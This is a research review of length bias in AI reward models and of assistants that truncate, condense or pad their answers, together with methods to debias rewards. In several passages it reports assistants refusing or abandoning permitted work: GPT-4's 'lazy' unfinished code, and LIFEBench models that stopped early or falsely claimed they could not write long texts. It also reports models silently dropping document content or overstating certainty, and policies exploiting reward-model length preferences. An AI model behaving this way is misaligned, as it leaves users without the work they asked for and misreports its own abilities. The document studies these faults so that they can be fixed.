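Some recent reward models appear to penalise length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution and one incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. Llama then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, which brought the average to 477 words.

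Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the original correct one and then with the lengthened correct one. The table shows how often it gave the correct solution the higher score.

| Reward model | Original correct solution | Lengthened correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
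| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that was much longer, which shows length bias. The other four did worse when the correct solution was the long one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

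The table is weaker evidence for a preference for brevity than it appears. The shorter solutions were of ordinary length, so the test can't show that any reward model would favour a condensed answer over a normal one. The rewrite instruction was to add explanation and context, which mixes useful detail with padding. No incorrect solutions were lengthened for comparison, so a reward model may have scored the rewrites lower for another reason, such as awkward wording or a new mistake. All four newer models still chose the long correct solution more often than not.

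An incorrect solution shouldn't gain an advantage because the correct one is wordy. A policy trained on scores that allow this could benefit from keeping its solutions short, even if that made them somewhat less accurate.

With ordinary answers, the same reward models show little sign of a general preference for brevity. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set, all five tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Those figures combine answers to different prompts, however, and some prompts may need answers that are both longer and easier to score well on.

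Fein and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each prompt, which avoids this problem and is closer to reinforcement learning. The correlations for the four newer models were between −0.06 and 0.13 on AlpacaEval and close to zero on the maths problems. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023 with a similar measure. Current reward models therefore seem much less dependent on length, and only AllenAI's tended to score shorter answers slightly higher on AlpacaEval.

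Answers can get longer even when the correlation is weak. Li, Lou and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B, whose correlation on AlpacaEval was 0.13, as the reward model when Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length. So the same reward model can give a lower score to a padded maths solution and still help make ordinary answers longer. As in the worked example, optimisation can turn even a small effect on the score into a large change in length.

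The clearest example of a reward model favouring short answers after training on people's choices comes from a side experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who used raters' judgements of which reply was more harmless. Longer replies tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with this reward model didn't lengthen the policy's answers. A brief refusal is often harmless, so the raters may have been choosing refusals rather than short text. If so, training on their judgements might lead an assistant to decline to translate a document, but there is no particular reason it would lead the assistant to summarise the document instead.

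Evidence of a policy learning to shorten its answers has to come from rewards that aren't based on human preferences. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematical reasoning with a reward from a critic, a model that predicts whether a solution will turn out to be correct. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning through the problems. When they corrected the score for length, solutions grew longer or shorter depending on the strength of the correction. In one corrected run, solutions grew so long that the share finishing within the length limit fell from 36% to 2%.

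This is good evidence that a reward can make answers either longer or shorter. But the experiment involved no raters and no KL penalty, so it can't show how much a slight human preference for brevity would shorten an ordinary assistant's answers.

The choice of training problems can also affect response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes a model that handles images and text, trained on problems with checkable answers. The model's responses became much shorter when the researchers used one dataset alone, and longer when they added a second dataset of maths problems. One possible reason is that short responses were more often correct on the first dataset. Developers now combine this kind of training with training on preferences, so an assistant could become terse even if no rater preferred terse answers.

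### When raters want opposite things

All these calculations assume that raters share a single preference. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, looked at what happens when preferences differ. In their first example, one person likes iced coffee, another likes it hot, and each chooses between pairs of cups at random temperatures. If the data don't record who made each choice, a model trained on them learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys.

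The researchers then repeated the experiment with text. Two language models acted as raters, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. For each of 32,768 pairs of sentences, the researchers picked one of the two models at random to choose between the sentences. The table shows how often each model favoured the shorter sentence, and the average of the two.

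| Comparison | Rater trained on short sentences | Rater trained on long sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Short over long | 100% | 5% | 53% |
| Medium over long | 98% | 16% | 57% |

Both raters had strong preferences, but their choices averaged out fairly close to an even split. The training method assumed that all the choices came from one person, and someone who made them all would seem to hardly care about length. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the models that served as raters.

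When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model trained on those choices learned to write both kinds and mostly avoided medium ones. The compromise in the first experiment therefore came from mixing two raters, not from a general difficulty in learning to write at two lengths.

Real raters are unlikely to be as extreme as these models, and a sentence of 50 tokens is far shorter than most assistants' answers. But in Chen and colleagues' study, some participants asked for shorter answers and others for longer ones. If some raters want only the gist of a document and others want every paragraph, training on their combined choices could produce an answer too long for the first group and incomplete for the second. Nobody seems to have tested this with human raters.

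A developer could avoid the problem by recording which rater made each choice and learning each rater's preferences separately. Separating the preferences is much harder without those records. Dumoulin and colleagues could tell the two coffee drinkers apart using only their choices, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

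## When assistants summarise instead of giving the full text

Assistants sometimes return part of a text, or a condensed version, when the user asked for all of it. Users complained about this in late 2023, calling GPT-4 "lazy". Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models still lose content when editing documents and stop early when asked for many pages. Little of this evidence points to raters as the cause. Short example answers are better supported as a cause. Some of the same models also write far too much when a single line would do.

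### The complaints about "lazy" GPT-4

On 28 November 2023, ChatGPT user Rohit Krishnan listed several tasks that it had refused or left unfinished. Digital Trends quoted part of the post: "Write a table? Here's the first three lines." The Decoder reported in *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* that other users had complained of incomplete answers, especially in code. Such code may contain a comment like "add the remaining functions here" in place of the functions, and the program won't work until the user writes them.

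OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's X account on 8 December that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional", and added that model behaviour can be unpredictable. In later posts, which The Decoder reported, OpenAI said that a fault might affect only some prompts and go unnoticed for a long time. It also said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with quite different writing styles and different refusal behaviour.

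If OpenAI did not change the model after 11 November, training cannot have made it lazier in the weeks that followed. Earlier preference training could still have given it a habit that users were slow to notice.

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo that completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly (*New embedding models and API updates*). The update was intended to reduce "laziness", which OpenAI described as cases "where the model doesn't complete a task". OpenAI didn't explain what it had fixed (The Decoder, *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*). In February, its chief executive said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*).

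In its statements on the episode, OpenAI confirmed the problem but said almost nothing about its cause. It didn't mention raters or give figures for how often the model left work unfinished.

OpenAI mentioned that it compares new models in A/B tests, in which different users get different models. If users in such a test had responded well to shorter answers, OpenAI might have chosen the model that wrote them. There is no sign that this happened, and the unfinished work annoyed the users who posted about it.

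### Content lost in editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and code. Most are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

Every edit in the benchmark has a reverse. For example, the model splits a ledger into files by expense type, then gets an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers don't need a separate correct answer. They ran ten pairs of edits in a row and scored the result for similarity to the original, using a different program for each field. The recipe program, for instance, compares ingredients, steps and tips, and ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg.

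| Model | Similarity after 2 edits | Similarity after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

A low score can come from missing text or from errors in the text the model kept. In 38 of the fields, Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting items. If a recipe with ten ingredients came back with eight and scored 0.7, they would attribute 0.2 of the loss to the two missing ingredients and the other 0.1 to corruption of what remains.

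Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those shares hold across all 52 fields, GPT-4o lost about 60% of a document to deletion over 20 edits, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 6% or 7%. Counting entries can miss deletions, since a model that drops five entries and invents five others ends up with the right number.

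Newer models seem to omit much less than older ones did. Of the 19 models tested, 17 kept Python files essentially intact through all 20 edits, which would be unlikely if they often replaced functions with placeholder comments. One likely reason is that developers can train models on code by running it, and a program with missing functions usually fails.

GPT-5.4 reviewed about 12,400 individual edits in other fields and judged that the model had attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them. The researchers had deliberately sampled both good and bad results, so this isn't the rate a user would see.

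Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Depending on the model and the material, 24% to 64% of paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain.

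Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Dropping "possibly" shortens a sentence by only one word, so these changes are weak evidence of a habit of condensing. But they show that a rewrite can look complete and still leave out something a doctor needs.

### Long documents that stop early

Users who ask for a long text often get a much shorter one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese, with target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). They scored each answer by how far it missed the target:

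deviation = (actual length − requested length) ÷ requested length

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if the answer is too long

An answer at half the requested length scores 8, while one at 1.5 times the requested length scores 37. The researchers penalise short answers more because a user can delete extra text but can't restore what is missing.

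Most models did reasonably well at short lengths, but none consistently scored above 40 once the target reached 4,096 words. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of answers on average ended early or were refusals, some of which included a false claim that the model couldn't write that much. Performance also fell in 21 of the 26 models when the researchers gave them a longer text to continue. This matters for translation and rewriting, where long answers nearly always have long source texts.

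The models seem to estimate the length of their own answers poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count to each answer. Models typically exceeded short targets but gave too low a count, and fell short of long targets but gave too high a count. GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the requested word count regardless of how much it had written.

In two of the four models studied, requesting more words made the special token that ends an answer less probable, but only up to about 2,048 words. At the longest target lengths, this pattern held in none of the four models and often reversed.

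Planning helped a great deal. For four models, the researchers wrote an outline like a book's table of contents and had each model refine it before writing. The table shows the average deviation from an 8,192-word target on creative writing tasks.

| Model | Without an outline | With an outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 52% | 11% |

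Without the outline, GPT-4o mini must have written too little, because it scored 1.7 and an answer 85% too long would have scored 18. It therefore wrote roughly 1,200 of the 8,192 words. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

### Too much and too little from one model

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, looked for the opposite fault. Their YapBench has 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some are factual questions, some ask for a single line of code, and others are so vague that the assistant should just ask what the user means. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted the extra characters in the model's reply:

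excess = max(0, length of reply − length of shortest sufficient reply)

A user who wants to count the lines in a file, for instance, needs only the 14-character command "wc -l file.txt". A 173-character reply that also explains the command has an excess of 159 characters.

The researchers took the median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. Across 76 models, this average ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier (the correlation with release date was 0.21).

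YapBench also recorded unrequested recaps. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming, told the story at length and then repeated the main points under "In summary". Such a recap is padding, which is very different from a summary that replaces the text a user asked for, though users might call both unwanted summarising.

YapBench's formula can't detect an answer that is too short, because any reply shorter than the sufficient answer gets an excess length of zero. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still abridge every contract it translates.

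Several models write too little when asked for long text and too much when asked for short answers. GPT-4o mini fell 85% short of LIFEBench's 8,192-word target, but wrote a median of 373 unneeded characters in response to YapBench's requests for one line of code. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 57% short of the long target and wrote 667 unneeded characters. GPT-4 Turbo, from the family that users called lazy, wrote 616, or about a hundred words. YapBench doesn't specify the version, so the model tested may date from after OpenAI's update.

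A simple explanation is that a model's answers stay close to a familiar length, so they vary less in length than the tasks require. Suppose, as an invented rule, that a model writes √(900 × n) words when the task needs n. It would write 120 words for a task that needs 16, 900 for one that needs 900, and only 2,700 for one that needs 8,100. The model would write too much for short tasks and too little for long ones without having a general preference for long or short answers.

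Models also tend to add text when the instructions don't specify a length. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked Mistral 7B to improve summaries that it or others had written, and the new versions were longer in 59% to 75% of cases. This older model had no general tendency to condense.

### What each cause predicts

People have proposed several causes for the summarising habit, and each makes a different prediction.

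| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer shorter or summarised text | The model leaves out more after preference training, and the reward model scores a condensed version above the full one |
| Short example answers in supervised fine-tuning | The model stops early even before preference training, and longer examples help |
| A length penalty in the reward | The model leaves out more once the developer adds the penalty |
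| An output limit | The text breaks off at the limit, and shorter documents come through whole |
| A system prompt, meaning hidden instructions from the developer | The habit disappears when the same model runs without the prompt |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some faults have other causes. An assistant that merges a ledger wrongly, for example, may just have made a mistake.

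### Raters' preferences

An earlier case shows why it is important to check how a model was trained before blaming training on human feedback. In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time to odd questions such as "are bugs real?". When they asked for a random number up to 100, it often chose 97. A widely read analysis attributed this to RLHF, and its author discussed the idea with dozens of people over several months without being corrected. The author later added a correction, after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF.

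Human judgements may still have influenced text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said publicly that its InstructGPT models for customers used the same human feedback data as its research models, with a "similar but slightly different training method". The mistake was to infer a particular training method from the model's behaviour.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that rater preferences don't cause assistants to summarise. Raters slightly prefer longer answers and seldom choose ones cut down to the key points, and preference training usually makes answers longer. Borisov and colleagues mention preference training as a possible cause of the wordiness they measured, but they don't test this.

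Raters could still contribute to this summarising without preferring short text. If they rarely read the end of a long answer, they won't penalise a missing ending as much as they should. They may also judge very few long documents. A reward model trained mostly on short answers learns almost nothing about how to score a translation with page 12 missing, so its score would depend on how well preferences about short answers carry over to long ones.

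### Short examples and early training

Zhang and colleagues tested four base models, which have had no fine-tuning or preference training. They put a few examples in the prompt to show the models how to answer, then asked for 8,192 words.

| Base model | Average length | Refused outright | Refused, then tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,090 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,077 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
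| Qwen2.5 7B | 913 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 567 | 2.9% | 18.1% |

All four models stopped far too early and did worse than the versions with further training. The researchers conclude that the problem begins mainly in pre-training, probably because the training text contains too few long documents, and that later training may add to it.

This is the most direct evidence against raters as the original cause, at least for long documents, because these models had not yet been trained on raters' preferences. But the examples in the prompt may have been short, and base models tend to imitate such examples. The training text may also have included conversations with earlier chatbots, which would explain why a base model refuses at all. If so, the new models could have learned some of those chatbots' habits, including any that came from the chatbots' raters.

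LongWriter, a 2024 project, proposed that models seldom write more than the longest answers they have learned to imitate, and tested this by fine-tuning two small models on very long answers. In LIFEBench, these models scored 22 and 32 points higher on 8,192-word requests than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B.

The Llama version got worse at following length instructions. Its average deviation over all target lengths was 102%, compared with 70% for the ordinary model. No answer can be more than 100% too short, so it must sometimes have written more than twice the target length. This would be expected if a model picks up its usual length from the examples it imitates. With the outlines, the models also wrote much longer texts without any new training, so they were able to write at length but didn't do so by default.

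### Penalties, limits and hidden instructions

A length penalty could produce a model that both pads its answers with unneeded explanation and condenses long texts. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every word. An unneeded explanation of 100 words lowers the reward by 0.1, so the model will keep writing it if the reward model adds 0.2 for a helpful tone. Cutting an 8,000-word translation to 4,000 words reduces the penalty by 4 points. The full translation is then worth writing only if the reward model scores it at least 4 points above the condensed one, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means predicting that raters would choose it about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on few long documents might not predict such a strong preference.

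These numbers are invented, and developers rarely publish the penalties they use. OpenAI didn't say whether GPT-4 Turbo's training included one. A developer can easily check the prediction by training the same model with and without the penalty, but an outsider can't.

Output limits explain some of the shortfalls. When Zhang and colleagues asked 26 models for as much text as their stated maximum allowed, up to 32,768 words, only seven reached the target even in their longest 10% of answers. Of the models that fell short, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some of the Qwen models did so because they hit their output limit. The others stopped well before reaching it.

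An output limit is an even less likely explanation for the losses in DELEGATE-52, where most of the original documents were short. GPT-5.4 did lose more from longer documents, scoring 91.4% after 20 edits with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000. But the score fell gradually as length increased, and GPT-5.4 can write much more than 10,000 tokens in one answer.

A developer can shorten answers by writing "be concise" in the system prompt. System prompts can't explain the wordiness in YapBench, however, because Borisov and colleagues ran every model without one. OpenAI's January update to address GPT-4's laziness was a new model for developers, who write their own system prompts, and OpenAI compared it with the previous version of that model. This suggests that at least part of the problem was in the model itself, though ChatGPT's own instructions could have made it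 worse.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would come from comparing checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from before and after preference training. Researchers would give each checkpoint tasks that require the full text, such as translating a contract, reformatting a long table or returning a whole program with one function corrected. They would measure coverage, the share of the source's sentences, rows or functions that appear in the answer. Length alone wouldn't measure this, because a good German translation may be longer or shorter than its English source.

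The researchers would train two reward models, one on the original preference pairs and one on a length-balanced set in which the longer answer wins half the time. They would then use each reward model to train a separate policy from the same checkpoint. To rule out the other causes, they would leave out system prompts and length penalties and set the output limit far above the length of a full answer. They would also need several runs of each kind, since OpenAI reports that runs on the same data can turn out differently.

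| Coverage before preference training | After training on original pairs | After training on balanced pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Raters' choices favour shorter text |
| High | Low | Low | Something else in preference training, such as omissions that raters missed |
| Low | Low | Low | Earlier training, such as short examples |
| Low | High | Low | Raters' choices favour longer text and correct an earlier fault |

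Balancing the pairs may not stop the reward model from favouring length, as the earlier RLCD experiment showed, so the researchers would need to check the new reward models for this bias before using them for training.

The original pairs may also contain hardly any full-length documents. Researchers should collect new pairs, each with a complete translation and a fluent condensed version, and tell raters that the user asked for the whole text. If raters choose the complete version nearly every time but the reward model often scores the condensed version higher, the fault is in what the reward model learned. If raters often choose the condensed version, researchers could ask them to check it against the source and then choose again. Raters who switch probably missed the omissions the first time, and the rest may prefer the condensed version.

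## Ways to remove length from the reward

Balancing preference pairs by length is one of several ways to stop a reward model from favouring answers for their length. Developers can also change the reward model, the optimisation that follows, or the request the assistant receives. Researchers designed most of these methods to stop assistants from writing too much. Some would work equally well against a bias towards short answers, but others would make it worse.

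### Changing the preference pairs

To balance a dataset by length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of ten tokens. If the chosen answer were about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300 at random. The longer answer then wins half the time at every length difference, so length doesn't help a reward model predict the choice.

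Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe the same method for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, whose preference data contained 221,866 comparisons. They report that narrower steps remove more of the bias. If one step covers every gap from 1 to 100 tokens, the winning answer might be 90 tokens longer in some pairs and only 10 tokens shorter in others, so length would still predict the choice. Even with balancing, they could not eliminate all of their reward model's biases.

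Balancing can correct a bias in either direction because it removes pairs from whichever side has more, but Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with it. The table also includes another of their methods, which added mismatched pairs where a prompt's rejected answer counted as better than the chosen answer to a different prompt.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Choices predicted correctly | Correlation between score and length |
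|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| WebGPT | Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Stack | Original | 70% | 0.55 |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Stack | Mismatched pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| RLCD | Original | 80% | 0.67 |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| RLCD | Mismatched pairs added | 80% | 0.43 |

On WebGPT and Stack, length balancing nearly removed the link between reward and length but made the reward models less accurate. Some loss is inevitable on WebGPT, because always picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time and a balanced reward model can't use that rule. But the balanced WebGPT model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had learned very little about what else raters wanted.

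The balanced Stack model kept more of its accuracy. The policy trained with it gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 with the ordinary reward model. AI judges preferred these answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened the policy's answers from 94 tokens to 82, but the judges preferred them only 44% of the time.

The mismatched pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. They mainly teach the reward model that an answer should address its prompt. They should also counter a bias toward either short or long answers, because the answers that lost in the original data, whether mostly short or mostly long, win in the new pairs.

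Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra preference pairs aimed at specific faults. For wordiness, they took pairs in which neither answer was wordy and had GPT-4o pad the rejected one, which gave the reward models more examples in which the padded answer was rejected. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

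Across the five features, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). The rate fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

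This method corrects only a bias towards long answers. If a reward model already preferred short answers, the method would strengthen that preference. To correct a brevity bias, a developer would have to shorten the rejected answer instead, for example by cutting a paragraph from a translation.

### Changing the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality score q and a length score l. During training, the two scores together have to predict raters' choices:

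P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) + l(A) − q(B) − l(B))

Another part of the loss pulls the two scores apart:

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

This is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score rises exactly in step with it. The length score should then capture the part of raters' choices that length explains. The researchers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

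On OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, one method of removing length from the reward lowered Kendall's tau between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The quality score still favoured longer answers within pairs. It matched the raters' choice in 82% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 45% where they had chosen the shorter one. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality score favoured it in about 73%, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. This may be because ODIN measures correlation across answers to many prompts. That correlation can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

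ODIN is only partly suited to correcting a brevity bias. It penalises any correlation, positive or negative, between the quality score and length. But the length score has to rise with length, so it can't capture a preference for short answers. A developer would need to reverse the sign of the length term.

Developers can also correct a finished reward model by estimating the effect of length on its scores and subtracting it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes one such method, locally weighted regression, which estimates the effect at each length from answers of similar length.

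Invented scores for the landlord's notice illustrate the method. A reward model gives 1.6 to the 46-word reply with its pleasantries and 1.2 to the clean 34-word translation. The gap of 0.4 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that raters choose the padded reply. If answers of about 46 words average 1.5 and answers of about 34 words average 0.9, subtracting these averages leaves 0.1 for the padded reply and 0.3 for the clean one, which should now win 55% of the time. If short answers had the higher average, the subtraction would favour the longer reply instead, so this method can correct a bias towards either long or short answers.

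Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build a similar estimate into training:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
3. They train the reward model further on the preference pairs, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the network can keep up as the bias changes.

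The small network can learn a curved relationship between length and score, whereas a fixed penalty per token fits only a straight line. In the paper's example, scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or dipped slightly, so a fixed penalty that was right for short answers would be too high for long ones.

The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma2-9B agreed with the recorded choices in test pairs from HH-RLHF.

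| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias Fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Bias Fitting came closest to treating the two kinds of pair equally. Raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs. The figures imply that the ordinary reward model favoured it in about 69% and the Bias Fitting model in about 54%, slightly less often than the raters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really prefer detail, in which case the ideal correlation between reward and length wouldn't be zero.

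Bias Fitting also used the reward models to relabel preference pairs for DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, answers averaged 174 tokens after training on Bias Fitting's labels and 254 after training on the ordinary reward model's. GPT-4 preferred the model with shorter answers to the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the model with longer answers. The method should work against a brevity bias too, because the small network learns whatever pattern exists and the penalty applies to correlations of either sign.

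Other attempts have removed much less. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over their lengthened maths solutions and subtracted the average for the original solutions. They scaled the difference to a length of one and called it p. It is the direction in which a representation tends to move when a solution gets wordier. They then removed that direction from every representation:

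new h = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h lies along p. The formula leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged.

Removing the direction p works against a bias towards either long or short answers, because the reward model can no longer add or deduct points for wordiness along p. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, which had favoured long maths solutions. It rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had marked them down.

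In Fein and colleagues' test with 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the correction lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five reward models. They calculated a new direction from 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from maths, so developers may need examples that resemble the intended use. General accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. Correcting for length may still have side effects, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect the optimisation towards others.

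### Changing the optimisation

A length penalty leaves the reward model as it is and charges the policy for each token it writes:

adjusted reward = r − α × length

In the earlier worked example, the score rose by 0.0016 per token and training made the average answer 100 tokens longer. Setting α to 0.0016 would cancel that growth, but 0.0032 would make the average answer 100 tokens shorter than before training. The right value is hard to find because, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out, the relation between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's answers change.

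A length penalty is meant to correct a bias towards long answers, so it would make a bias towards short ones worse. The remedy for a brevity bias is a bonus for each word. Singhal and colleagues mention that Murray and Chiang used such a bonus in 2018 for machine translation systems whose output was too short.

Singhal and colleagues scaled their own penalty to the rewards:

adjusted reward = r + (1 − length ÷ N) × σ

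N is the maximum desired length in tokens, and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. If N is 200 and σ is 0.5, a 100-token answer gains 0.25 and a 300-token answer loses 0.25.

With this penalty, training failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward didn't rise. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94 without the penalty, but AI judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers only 44% of the time. The researchers also tried rescaling the rewards, raising the KL weight and leaving overlong answers out of training. In every run that succeeded, answers still ended up longer than before training.

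More recent methods can do better. Li, Lou and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's answers near their original length by discounting the reward for long ones. They found that answers grew early in training, then shrank once their quality had levelled off. Their method also corrects only for long answers.

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a charge, but *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows how to include one. Its researchers started from the reward with the length penalty and repeated DPO's derivation, which adds a term to the formula:

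P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(g + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

Here g is the difference in reward that DPO infers from the model's probabilities, and it is zero when training starts. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one. The formula then gives a probability of 60% instead of 50%, as if the model had already learned part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 40 tokens shorter, the probability is 40% and the model learns more.

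The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong. When Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used the method for comparison in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, they had to reverse the sign in the formula. A negative α would make DPO favour longer answers, which a developer would want when correcting a brevity bias.

In tests on HH-RLHF and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were only slightly longer. A larger β also limits length, but it restricts every other change to the policy. When GPT-4 compared policies with the same average length, those with a small β and a length term had higher win rates than those with a large β, by nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% on the summaries.

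*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* proposes changing how DPO calculates an answer's probability, so that length has less influence on training. Answers became 10% to 40% shorter. The researchers designed this change to reduce wordiness and didn't present it as a remedy for answers that are too short.

### Changing the request

Yuan and colleagues argue that the right length often depends on information that isn't in the prompt, such as whether the user is reading on a phone. They trained a model to follow a stated length limit rather than aim for one ideal length.

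One method takes existing preference pairs and adds an instruction to answer in a certain number of words or fewer. Suppose a rater had chosen a 150-word answer over a 90-word one. With a limit of 160 words, both answers comply and the 150-word answer still wins. With a limit of 120 words, the 150-word answer is too long, so the 90-word answer wins. If the rater had chosen the 90-word answer, it would win under either limit.

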